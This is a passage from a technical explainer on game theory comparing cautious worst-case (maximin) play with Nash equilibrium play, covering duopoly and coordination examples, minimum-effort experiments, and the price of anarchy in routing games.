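| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses T or B with equal probability, the column player does the same with L and R, and they earn 1.5 and 2 on average. If both play safe, the row player chooses B two thirds of the time, the column player always chooses L, and each earns 7/3 on average, or about 2.33.

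The column player never uses M in equilibrium, but its presence is why caution helps. Without M, the cautious row player would choose B only a quarter of the time, and both players would get 1.5. With M available, the row player chooses B more often to guard against getting 0 from T, and B with L happens to be the best outcome for the pair.

When each player has only two actions, a cautious pair cannot both earn more than they would in any equilibrium. Suppose they did. Every equilibrium gives each player at least their security level, so both would earn more than that level. Let Left be the column that gives the row player's mixture the higher payoff, and Top the row that gives the column player's mixture the higher payoff.

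- The row player's worst case is then Right. If Bottom did better than Top against Right, the row player could raise its guarantee by moving towards Bottom. So Top is at least as good against Right. By the same reasoning, Left is at least as good as Right for the column player against Bottom.
- If neither player wants to leave Top–Left, it is an equilibrium, and it pays both players at least what their cautious mixtures earned.
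- If the row player prefers Bottom against Left, then Bottom–Left is an equilibrium, and it pays the row player at least as much as the cautious pair did.
- If the column player prefers Right against Top, the same holds for the column player at Top–Right.

So in every case some equilibrium leaves at least one player no worse off than caution does. When one player has a third action, in some games both players do better with caution than in equilibrium, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this ranking survives small changes to the payoffs. The opposite ranking, where both players do better in an equilibrium than with caution, is just as robust and already occurs when each player has two actions.

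Either ranking is possible because the two rules use different parts of the payoff table. A player finds a best reply by comparing its own actions while holding the other side's action fixed. If someone paid the agent a bonus whenever the other side chose R, those comparisons would stay the same, and so would the equilibria. But the worst case would change, because finding it means comparing payoffs across the other side's actions. Using adjustments of this kind, Hargreaves Heap and Seven build two games with the same equilibrium, which yields 5.25, and the same maximin action, which guarantees 4. When both players choose the maximin action, they earn 6 each in one game and 5 each in the other.

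### How often caution wins

To gauge frequency, Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined every symmetric game with three actions per player in which each player ranks the nine possible outcomes from 1 to 9 with no ties. Because these are only rankings, they considered only pure strategies. Of the 60,480 distinct games, 56,000 have at least one pure equilibrium.

| Comparison, for both players | Games with a pure equilibrium | Games with exactly one |
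|---|---|---|
| Cautious pair does better than every equilibrium | 1.83% | 3.86% |
| Cautious pair does at least as well as every equilibrium | 38.58% | 76.58% |
| Some equilibrium does better than the cautious pair | 54.25% | 23.42% |

The right-hand column, which covers games with exactly one equilibrium, is the fairer test because in games with several, the cautious pair has to beat every equilibrium to count as a win, while equilibrium play needs only one good equilibrium. With exactly one equilibrium, the two rules lead to the same outcome in 72.72% of games. In the rest, equilibrium play wins about six times as often as caution, although Hargreaves Heap and Seven are right that neither rule dominates the other. The count treats every possible ranking as equally likely, which may not hold in real dealings.

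They use the result to challenge an old argument, associated with the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition weeds out anyone who does not maximise. In another of their three-action games, two cautious players earn 6.125 each and two equilibrium players earn 5.75 each. When one of each type meets, the cautious player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. An equilibrium player entering a cautious population therefore does worse than the existing members, while a cautious player entering an equilibrium population does as well as the existing members, and better whenever it meets another cautious player. In a population containing only these two types, caution would spread.

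This result depends on self-protection. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also examined a hostile rule, under which a player minimizes the most its partner can get. This caps the partner at its security level. Every equilibrium gives the partner at least that much, so a hostile player can never leave both players better off than in equilibrium.

### Two cautious firms

The economic examples make it easier to see where the gain comes from. One is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 20 minus their total output, and each unit costs 8 to make, so the margin on the first unit is 12. Neither firm can produce more than a fixed capacity.

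In equilibrium each firm makes 4 units, the price is 12, and each earns 16. A cautious firm assumes its rival will produce at full capacity, and chooses the output that earns most in that case. With a capacity of 6, this is 3 units, which guarantees a profit of at least 9. But if both firms are cautious, they make only 6 units in total, the price is 14, and each earns 18. The table shows the results for a cautious pair at four capacities. Buyers' surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid.

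| Capacity | Output of each cautious firm | Price | Profit of each | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 | 10 | 2 |

At a capacity of 4, cautious play and equilibrium play coincide, and the first row also gives the equilibrium result for the larger capacities. At 6, the cautious firms reach the highest joint profit available, as a cartel would. Together they gain 4, while the buyers lose 14. At 10, each firm fears that its rival will produce so much that it barely produces anything itself, and both the firms and the buyers lose.

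In two other examples from Hargreaves Heap and Seven, caution benefits the players without harming anyone else. In the first, two players each divide 100 units of resources between weapons and production, then split the total output in proportion to their weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on weapons and ends up with 50. A cautious player assumes that its rival will spend everything on weapons, leaving little to fight over, so it spends only 41.4. Two cautious players end up with 58.6 each. In the second example, two players share a system that is safe if either one's protection works, and each is tempted to rely on the other. A cautious player assumes that the other will do nothing, so it protects the system as if it were alone. If safety is worth 100 to each player, and protection that works with probability x costs 100x², two cautious players each choose a probability of one half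 and earn 50. In equilibrium, they choose one third and earn 44.4.

Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, argued that players need restraint and cooperation to do better than the maximin solution. In these three examples, players who prepare for the worst happen to show that restraint, since they produce less, arm less or protect more, which also helps the other side. In the stag hunt, however, they leave the joint task, which hurts the other side.

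### A cautious agent and a willing partner

All of these gains come from comparing a cautious pair with an equilibrium pair. That comparison doesn't fit an agent whose partner would have cooperated anyway. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also study meetings between a cautious player and an equilibrium player, but in those cases they mostly ask whether the cautious player earns at least as much as its partner. It can do so and still earn less than it could have. In one of their ranked games, the cautious player gets 4 and the equilibrium player gets 3, but the cautious player would have got 5 by matching its partner's action.

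The next table shows how much the agent loses by being cautious with an unconditional cooperator. Losses are relative to both sides doing their part in the best joint outcome, and negative numbers are gains.

| Game | Agent loses | Partner loses | Pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duopoly, capacity 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duopoly, capacity 10 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Game with L, M and R, agent choosing the row | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
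| Weapons and production | −58.6 | 100 | 41.4 |
| Shared protection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In two cases the cautious choice is what a cooperator would have chosen, so nothing is lost. In the duopoly with a capacity of 10, the agent makes 1 unit instead of 3 and leaves more of the market to its partner, who earns 24 instead of 18. The weapons game has the most lopsided outcome. Two cautious players do better than two equilibrium players, but if the partner spends nothing on weapons, the agent's 41.4 units win it the entire output and the partner ends up with nothing. Both would have had 100 if the agent had also disarmed.

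## How much is lost in games with many equilibria?

Suppose two delivery agents have to hand over a shipment at one of ten depots and cannot talk first. Any depot works if both go there. Each of the ten matches is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched depots alone would miss the handover. Game theorists call this a coordination game and each way of matching a convention. The payoff that worst-case play guarantees in such a game shrinks as the number of conventions grows, but caution causes only part of the shortfall.

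### The guarantee when partners must match

Say there are n conventions. The agent earns a_i > 0 if both sides choose convention i and 0 if they choose different ones. If the agent plays convention i with probability p_i, it earns p_i × a_i on average against a partner using that convention. Its worst case is the smallest of these n products.

The agent does best by making all the products equal, because otherwise it could raise the smallest one by shifting some probability to it. Call the common value v. Then p_i = v/a_i, so the agent plays each convention in proportion to 1/a_i. The probabilities add up to 1, which gives

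v = 1 / (1/a_1 + 1/a_2 + … + 1/a_n)

No mixture guarantees more than v, because the agent would have to play each convention i with a probability above v/a_i, and those probabilities would add up to more than 1.

| Value of a match on each convention | Guarantee | Best match | Best match ÷ guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 (two conventions) | 4/3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 (battle of the sexes) | 2/3 | 2 | 3 |
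| 1 each, n conventions | 1/n | 1 | n |
| 4, 2 and 0.1 | 0.093 | 4 | 43 |

The ratio in the last column is the largest a_i times the sum of the 1/a_i. Multiplying this out gives n terms, each at least 1, so the ratio is at least n. The ratio has no upper limit.

The last row adds a third convention, worth only 0.1, to the game of two conventions. Worst-case play then chooses the new convention 93% of the time, because the agent needs frequent matches on it to earn as much as it does from occasional matches on the others. Against a partner using the best convention, the agent averages 0.093 instead of 4. In the battle of the sexes, the agent plays its own favourite only a third of the time. Its guarantee of 2/3 is less than the 1 it would get by going along with a partner who always made the other choice.

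### What an agent with no information could earn

If each of the ten depots is worth 1, the guarantee is 1/10, which is 90% less than what is available. But the agent loses nothing by playing cautiously if it has no idea where its partner will go and all ten depots are equally likely. Any depot or mixture of depots then gives it a one in ten chance of a match, so every choice earns 1/10 on average.

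Now suppose the agent can predict the partner's depot and is right with probability q. Acting on the prediction earns q on average and worst-case play earns 1/n, so the loss from caution is q − 1/n. With ten depots and a prediction that is right half the time, the agent earns 0.5 by using it and 0.1 by ignoring it. Following the prediction is better whenever q is above 1/n, which is one in ten with ten depots and one in a hundred with a hundred depots.

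Worst-case play ignores predictions, and the protection it offers in return is worth very little here. The guarantee of 1/10 is an average, so the handover still fails nine times out of ten. It guards against a partner who finds out which depot the agent favours and deliberately goes elsewhere, but that partner would miss the handover too.

If the conventions are worth different amounts, worst-case play earns less than it could even when the agent can't predict which convention its partner will use. Against a partner equally likely to use the convention worth 4 or the one worth 2, always choosing the first earns 2 on average, while the maximin mixture earns 4/3. With the third convention added and all three equally likely, always choosing the first earns 1.33 and the maximin mixture earns 0.093.

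### Labels, signals and past play

An agent can often predict a partner's convention from information that a payoff table omits. This includes signals that both sides can see, the record of what people did before, and focal points, which are choices that stand out to both sides, such as the only depot next to an airport.

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives an example in which two drivers meet at an intersection and each either goes or stops. Both get 1 if exactly one of them goes, and 0 otherwise. When the drivers can't tell their roles apart, the only stable pattern is for half of all drivers to go, which gives each driver 1/2 on average. A stoplight that shows one driver green and the other red lets them both get 1 every time.

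The light doubles what drivers can earn together, but the security level stays at 1/2, so a driver who plans for the worst gains nothing from it. A driver can guarantee 1/2 on average by going or stopping at random with equal probability. No strategy can guarantee more, because the other driver might ignore the light and go half the time, which leaves the first driver with 1/2 on average whatever they do.

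Past play can be just as informative. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, tested whether people choose among equilibria based on the highest payoff, the most security or precedent. Players, usually in groups of nine, each picked a number from 1 to 7. They earned more when the group's median was high and when their own number was close to it. Matching a median of 7 paid $1.30, and matching a median of 1 paid $0.70. Picking 3 guaranteed at least $0.50, more than any other number did.

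According to Crawford, groups settled completely, within 5 or 10 rounds and with three minor exceptions, on the equilibrium set by their first median. They did so even when all seven matches paid the same, apparently by using the numbers as labels to coordinate. So after one round, each player could predict later medians very accurately. If the median was 5, matching it paid $1.10 and the safe choice of 3 paid $0.90. If it was 7, matching paid $1.30 and the safe choice paid $0.50. A worst-case player would still choose 3 in the tenth round, because its rule doesn't use evidence about what others are likely to choose.

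### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

A partner is also easier to predict if both players choose among equilibria in the same way. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Risk dominance compares what players would lose by guessing wrong about each other's choices.

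*An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) defines risk dominance through deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what it would lose by switching alone. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses. If the game is the same for both players, the risk-dominant action is also the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

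In Skyrms's stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A player who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the hare equilibrium, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, while the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. In the agents' version of the game, both losses are 1, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

| Game | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant | Worst-case play |
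|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (joint task or solo) | Joint task | Neither | Solo |
| Skyrms's stag hunt | Stag | Hare | Hare |
| Two conventions | A | A | B two thirds of the time |
| Battle of the sexes | Neither | Neither | Partner's favourite two thirds of the time |

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance where the two disagree. Worst-case play follows neither criterion. It can look like risk dominance, as in Skyrms's game, but risk dominance weighs the loss from joining when the partner stays out against the loss from staying out when the partner joins. Worst-case play depends only on the lowest payoff of each action, so in the game of two conventions it mostly picks the convention that both criteria reject.

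### The minimum-effort game

The best-known test of how people handle this conflict comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

The game resembles work on a team whose output depends on its slowest member, so any effort above the minimum is wasted. The table shows a player's earnings for three of the seven effort levels.

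| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Every outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium. A player who raises effort alone pays $0.10 a step and gains nothing, and a player who lowers it by a step saves $0.10 but loses $0.20. The equilibrium at 7 is payoff-dominant and pays each player $1.30, while the maximin choice of 1 pays $0.70 whatever the others do.

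One cautious player can do a lot of damage here. In a group of 15 where everyone else chooses 7, an agent that chooses 1 loses $0.60. Each of the other 14 players gets $0.10 instead of $1.30, so together they lose $16.80, or 28 times as much as the agent. In the median game, if one player in a group that has settled on 7 chooses a lower number, the median stays at 7.

High effort also requires much more trust in a large group than in a pair. If the others each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only when the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A single partner therefore needs to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while 14 others choosing independently each need to be more than 95% likely to do so.

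The results match this arithmetic. Crawford reports that in groups of 14 to 16, efforts varied widely in the first round, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of players chose an effort of 1. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% chose it by the fifth round, so players understood what the group could gain. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% chose 1 within five rounds.

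Some of the same people then played in pairs with the same payoffs. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When players got a new partner each round, efforts showed no clear trend.

People in the large groups could end up at 1 without being worst-case players, because 1 is the best reply once someone has chosen it and looks likely to do so again. A player with a good forecast and a player with no forecast would therefore make the same choice in a large group but opposite choices in a lasting pair. Worst-case players gave up $0.60 a round in those pairs, nearly half of what was available.

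Effort can fall quickly in large groups even when most players start out hopeful. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), groups of nine played eight rounds with the same payoffs. About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round. If each of a player's eight partners independently has an 80% chance of choosing 7, the chance that all eight do is only 17%. In three of the four groups, one player chose 1 in the first round, and the others' efforts soon fell.

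### Group size and the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt looked for a rule that would predict when groups reach high effort. In their version, a player earns the lowest effort in the group minus c times its own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. For two players and two effort levels, low effort is risk-dominant if c is above one half. To cover larger groups, they use a function called a potential, which here is the lowest effort minus the effort costs of all n players added together. If everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential is

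e − n·c·e = e(1 − nc)

The game's potential is largest at the highest effort if nc is below 1, and at the lowest effort if nc is above 1, where n is the number of players and c is the cost of effort. More players or costlier effort should therefore lower a group's effort. With payoffs rescaled to this form, the large groups that van Huyck and colleagues studied had c equal to one half and nc of at least 7. Their pairs had nc of exactly 1, which may be why the pairs who kept changing partners showed no trend.

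To test the prediction, Goeree and Holt had students choose efforts between 110 and 170 for ten rounds, with a new random partner each round and earnings in cents. First-round choices were similar whether the cost of effort was low (c = 1/4) or high (c = 3/4). Choices then diverged, and average effort in the last three rounds was 159 with the low cost and 126 with the high cost. In three-player groups, effort also rose when nc was 0.3 and fell when it was 1.5.

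The safe effort is 110 at either cost, because a higher effort always earns less against a partner who chooses 110. But the loss from choosing 110 differs a lot between the two costs. The table compares choosing 110 with matching a partner who chooses the average effort.

| | Cheap effort (c = 1/4) | Expensive effort (c = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort in the last three rounds | 159 | 126 |
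| Earnings from the safe effort, 110 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Earnings from matching the average | 119.25 | 31.5 |
| Loss from playing safe | 36.75 | 4 |
| Loss from choosing the average if the partner chooses 110 | 12.25 | 12 |

In both cases a safe player avoids a possible loss of about 12 cents. When effort is expensive, it gives up 4 cents for that protection, which could easily be a good trade. When effort is cheap, it gives up about 37 cents, and its partner loses another 49 cents.

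People respond even more sharply to more extreme costs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same range of efforts. Players coordinated on 170 when c was 0.1, but about half the choices were 110 when c was 0.9. The paper also calculates the largest regret an effort e can leave, which is the larger of c(e − 110), the regret if the partner chose 110, and (1 − c)(170 − e), the regret if the partner chose 170. These are equal at e = 170 − 60c, so a player who minimises its largest regret would choose 164 when c is 0.1 and 116 when c is 0.9. As in the traveller's dilemma, minimax regret is much closer to what people did than maximin, which gives 110 in both cases.

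### Talking first

Blume and Ortmann also ran eight groups in which every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round. Players could use the number to show what they planned to choose, but it wasn't binding, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. At the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of these eight groups and in none of the four groups without messages. With so few groups, the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

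The messages made no clear difference to first-round choices, since about 80% of players chose 7 with or without them. In later rounds, they kept most groups from dropping to lower efforts after someone chose a low one. Of the two groups that dropped anyway, one fell to 1 and the other settled around 4 and 5.

Robert Aumann raised a doubt about such messages that applies to this game. Every player benefits when the others raise their efforts, so someone planning to choose 4 would still announce 7 to encourage the others to choose it. An announcement of 7 is therefore weak evidence of what its sender will do. This could give a cautious player a reason to ignore messages altogether. But Blume and Ortmann found that 86% of players who announced 7 in the first round went on to choose it. The overstatement expected from Aumann's argument appeared mostly in the two groups that failed, where many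 players announced 7 and chose less. Messages were imperfect evidence, but ignoring them would have lost most of their value.

Players can reveal their intentions through actions alone. Blume and Ortmann recount that when other researchers had players of the median game bid for the right to play or pay a fixed entry fee, groups managed to coordinate on the best equilibrium. A fixed fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change the worst-case choice. But someone who pays a dollar to play presumably expects to earn more than a dollar, so the others can infer that this player isn't aiming for an equilibrium worth less.

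In the standard weakest-link game, players split the surplus equally, so a low contributor gets as much of it as anyone. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, let players bargain over the surplus instead. In theory, this could discourage effort by making returns less certain, or encourage it by letting the group penalise those who held it back. In their experiment, bargaining improved coordination.

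### When hopeful players earn less than cautious ones

Players who aim for a good equilibrium and miss it can earn less than they would have with worst-case play. In Blume and Ortmann's minimum-effort game, worst-case play means choosing 1 in all eight rounds, which would have earned $5.60. In the four groups without messages, players averaged between $4.23 and $4.90, and in three of those groups nobody earned more than $5.60. In the eight groups with messages, the average was above $7 in six and below $5 in two.

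Hargreaves Heap and Seven make the same point with a game in which each player has five actions, though three of these are enough to show the problem.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 12 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **y** | 1, 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **z** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by choosing x, even against the two omitted actions. The full game has exactly two equilibria, one where both choose y and one where both choose z. The row player prefers the first and the column player the second. If each tosses a coin between y and z, they match only half the time and each averages 1.75, less than the guarantee. If each insists on the equilibrium it prefers, both get 0. If both play cautiously and choose x, they get 3 and 12.

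The average payoff for players who seek an equilibrium depends on how often they match. If their matches are split equally between y and z, each player averages 3.5 times the probability of a match, which exceeds 2 only if they match more than about 57% of the time. Players with a shared history could easily match that often, but strangers might not.

This kind of failure can happen only when there is a safe action outside the conventions, such as x here, solo work in the stag hunt or an effort of 1. Without one, players who choose at random average at least as much as the guarantee. In the game of two conventions, a pair tossing coins earns 1.5 each, and the guarantee is 4/3. With n conventions, a pair choosing at random earns the ordinary average of the a_i divided by n. The guarantee is their harmonic mean divided by n, and the harmonic mean of positive numbers is never larger than their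 ordinary average.

A safe outside action also limits the loss from caution. Suppose each delivery agent could send its goods by ordinary post, for a payoff of 0.4 whatever the other agent does. An agent using worst-case play would choose the post and earn 0.4, whether there were ten depots or ten thousand, so a successful handover would be worth at most 2.5 times that guaranteed payoff. But a prediction of the partner's depot would have to be right more than 40% of the time to be worth acting on, up from 10% with ten depots and no post.

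Hargreaves Heap and Seven break down their count of ranked games with three actions per player by the number of pure equilibria. In 23% of the games with only one, that equilibrium is better for both players than the cautious outcome.

| Comparison, for both players | Two equilibria | Three equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium does better than the cautious pair | 70.22% | 75.69% |
| Cautious pair does at least as well as every equilibrium | 18.47% | 13.39% |
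| Cautious pair does better than every equilibrium | 0.92% | 0% |

The top row overstates how much players lose through caution in practice, because it assumes that they find the equilibrium that beats the cautious outcome. As the number of equilibria grows, the cautious action is also less likely to guarantee more than every equilibrium action. It does so in 14% of the games with two equilibria and in none of the games with three. With three actions and three equilibria, every action belongs to an equilibrium, including the cautious one.

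## How does the loss compare with the price of anarchy?

The price of anarchy is a standard measure in computer science of how much a group loses when its members all act in their own interest. It is the best total welfare the group could achieve divided by its total welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. The loss from worst-case play is also value that players fail to reach, but the two losses can differ widely in either direction because a player in an equilibrium makes a best reply to the others, and a worst-case player often does not.

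### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed the ratio under the name "coordination ratio". They wanted to know how much performance the internet loses because nobody directs its users. In their simplest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links, and an agent's delay is the total traffic on its link. If they take different links, each waits 1. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, which is also an equilibrium, the busier link carries 2 units half the time and 1 unit the other half. Its average load is 1.5, compared with 1 when they take different links, so the ratio is 3/2. They proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are.

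Two worst-case players would also toss coins here. An agent that favours one link does worse when its partner is on that link, so the lowest average delay it can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing evenly. In this game, two worst-case players therefore have the same average delay as players in the worst equilibrium.

Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium instead of the worst, a ratio now called the price of stability. In the stag hunt it is 1, because the better equilibrium is also the best joint outcome, so the players only have to coordinate on it. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 3, because the only equilibrium gives the pair 2 out of a possible 6.

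When a game's outcomes are measured as costs, such as delays, both ratios are inverted. The price of anarchy is then the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so it is at least 1.

The economist Arthur Pigou's example has two roads between the same two towns. Suppose 1,000 drivers make the trip. The first road always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 6 minutes for every hundred drivers on it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and less otherwise. The second road is never slower than the first, so in equilibrium all 1,000 drivers take it and spend 60 minutes each. If half of them took the first road instead, those 500 would still spend 60 minutes and the other 500 would spend 30, an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

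A linear delay is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic. In any network with linear delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, credit this bound to Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos. All equilibria in such a network have the same total delay, so the price of stability in Pigou's example is also 4/3.

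### Putting the measures on one scale

In the game of two conventions, where a match is worth 4 on A and 2 on B, the measures come apart.

| Outcome | Each player gets | Optimum divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | 4 | 1 |
| Best equilibrium (both on A) | 4 | 1 (price of stability) |
| Worst pure equilibrium (both on B) | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed equilibrium (each on A a third of the time) | 4/3 | 3 (price of anarchy) |
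| Security level | 4/3 | 3 |

The price of anarchy is 2 if only pure strategies count and 3 if players may randomise, so a quoted figure means little unless the type of equilibrium is stated. The guarantee of 4/3 comes from the formula for matching games and cannot exceed any of the equilibrium payoffs above it in the table.

1. In any equilibrium, each player gets at least its security level. A player getting less would switch to its maximin strategy.
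2. Adding up over the players, total welfare in every equilibrium is at least the sum of their security levels.
3. So the optimum divided by the sum of the guarantees is at least as large as the optimum divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

This gives

1 ≤ price of stability ≤ price of anarchy ≤ optimum ÷ sum of guarantees

The ratios make sense only when payoffs are non-negative, and the last one is infinite if the guarantees add up to zero. Tennenholtz's ratios are related to the last one, but they compare a single agent's guarantee with its own equilibrium payoff.

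The chain gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy but does not rank the payoffs of cautious players, so the next table adds two columns. The first covers the case where every player uses worst-case play, and the second covers a single cautious agent whose partners do their part in the best joint outcome whatever that agent does.

| Game | Price of stability | Price of anarchy | Optimum ÷ guarantees | Optimum ÷ welfare, all cautious | Optimum ÷ welfare, one cautious agent among cooperators |
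|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two conventions | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Game with L, M and R | 1.71 | 1.71 | 3.6 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Minimum effort, 15 players | 1 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 9.29 |

In the game with L, M and R, the players can guarantee themselves a total of only 5/3, but two cautious players earn a total of 14/3, more than the 3.5 they would get in equilibrium. A ratio based on guarantees therefore makes the loss from caution look nearly three times as large as it is here.

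In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, the loss is larger than the price of anarchy. In the worst equilibrium, each of the 15 players earns $0.70 instead of $1.30, so the price of anarchy is 1.86. But if one player chooses effort 1 while the others choose 7, the group earns $2.10 out of a possible $19.50. The price of anarchy doesn't limit that loss because the proof assumes that players would switch to their maximin strategy rather than accept less than their security level. The 14 cooperators don't switch, so they earn less than they could have guaranteed themselves.

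Neither ratio measures what happens when a cautious agent meets a cooperator, because the price of anarchy assumes that everyone is making a best reply and the guarantee assumes the most harmful partner possible. Both also add up the players' payoffs, which hides who bears the loss.

### A bound that does not need equilibrium

One objection to the price of anarchy is that real players may never reach an equilibrium, because they may fail to settle on the same one or find it too hard to compute. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many of the known bounds hold anyway, because their proofs use the equilibrium assumption only once. The 4/3 bound for roads is an example. Suppose a road's delay is ax + b, where x is its traffic in equilibrium, and let y be its traffic in the best possible arrangement.

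1. In equilibrium, no driver would save time by moving to the route it has in the best arrangement. Adding up over drivers, the total time in equilibrium is at most the sum, over all roads, of y(ax + b).
2. Since (y − x/2)² is never negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4. So y(ax + b) is at most y(ay + b) + ax²/4. Adding up over roads, the sum in step 1 is at most the best possible total time plus a quarter of the equilibrium total time.
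3. Three quarters of the equilibrium time is therefore at most the best possible time, so the ratio is at most 4/3.

Step 2 is algebra and holds for any traffic pattern. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if it satisfies an inequality of this kind. For every outcome, the costs that players would each face by switching alone to their part of the optimum must add up to at most λ times the optimal cost plus μ times the cost of that outcome. If μ is below 1, the price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). For the roads, λ is 1 and μ is 1/4. In linear games with fewer players, where each one noticeably slows the others, they are 5/3 and 1/3, which gives a bound of 5/2.

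Only step 1 depends on how the players behave, and it requires much less than equilibrium. Suppose the players repeat the game many times, and each player's average regret (how much better it would have done per round by always playing the best single action) fades to zero. Step 1 and the bound then hold on average, even if play never settles down. Simple learning algorithms make average regret fade to zero in any finite game.

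Players can have no regret and still do poorly. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four players choose among six resources, and each pays a cost equal to the number of players on its resource. They could all pay 1 by spreading out. Instead they cycle through patterns in which two players share a resource and the other two each have their own, so everyone pays 1.5 on average. Switching permanently to any one resource would also cost 1.5, so nobody has any regret. The bound of 5/2 applies to this loss.

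The price-of-anarchy bound covers worst-case players only when they happen to have no regret, as when two solo workers meet in the stag hunt. Otherwise their average regret never fades, because they don't learn from experience. In the game of two conventions, a worst-case player facing a partner who always uses A earns an average of 4/3 per round instead of 4, so its average regret is still 8/3 after a thousand rounds.

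Roughgarden's inequality does show how the bound weakens. In cost terms, the total is at most

(λ × optimal cost + sum of regrets) ÷ (1 − μ)

where a player's regret is what it would have saved by switching to its part of the optimum. If every player pays at most 50% more than its best reply would cost, the bound for the games with fewer players rises from 2.5 to 5. If players may pay three times as much as their best reply, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give no bound at all. Worst-case play sets no general limit on regret, so the price of anarchy cannot stand in for the cost of caution even in games where the bound is otherwise very robust.

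### Cautious drivers

Meir and Parkes offer a direct test on the same kind of road network. Each driver in their model has an estimate of the traffic on every road, perhaps from a traffic report, and thinks the true traffic could be anywhere from 1/r to r times that estimate. The driver takes the route with the shortest worst-case time, the time it would take if every road carried r times the estimated traffic. When r is 1, drivers trust the estimate and the result is the ordinary equilibrium. Meir and Parkes then calculate the time drivers actually spend.

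The table applies this to Pigou's two roads with 1,000 drivers and with 180. With 180, everyone should take the second road, and the trip then takes 10.8 minutes. The last column gives the worst ratio to the optimum in any network with linear delays, as proved by Meir and Parkes, or a range where they did not find the exact ratio.

| Uncertainty, r | Average minutes, 1,000 drivers (best: 45) | Average minutes, 180 drivers (best: 10.8) | Worst ratio in any linear network |
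|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10.8 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 46.7 | 10.8 | 1.07 to 1.11 |
| 2 | 45 | 10.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 10.8 | 1.33 to 2 |
| 10 | 54.6 | 30 | 2.78 to 5 |

Moderate caution removes the loss entirely. Selfish drivers crowd the second road because each ignores the delay they add for everyone else there. On a road with delay ax + b, one more driver raises the total time of all drivers by 2ax + b, which is that driver's own time plus the extra delay to the others. A driver with r = 2 fears a time of a(2x) + b, which is the same amount, so these drivers choose the roads a planner would choose for them, even though each considers only their own time.

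When drivers are more cautious than that, too few of them use the second road. With 180 drivers and r = 10, once 100 are on the second road, the next driver plans for 1,000 there and an hour's delay, so the other 80 take the first road. Those 80 spend 60 minutes each, while drivers on the second road spend 6. The average is 30 minutes, which is 2.78 times the optimum and more than double what the 4/3 bound allows. Step 1 of the proof fails here because each of the 80 could save 54 minutes by switching.

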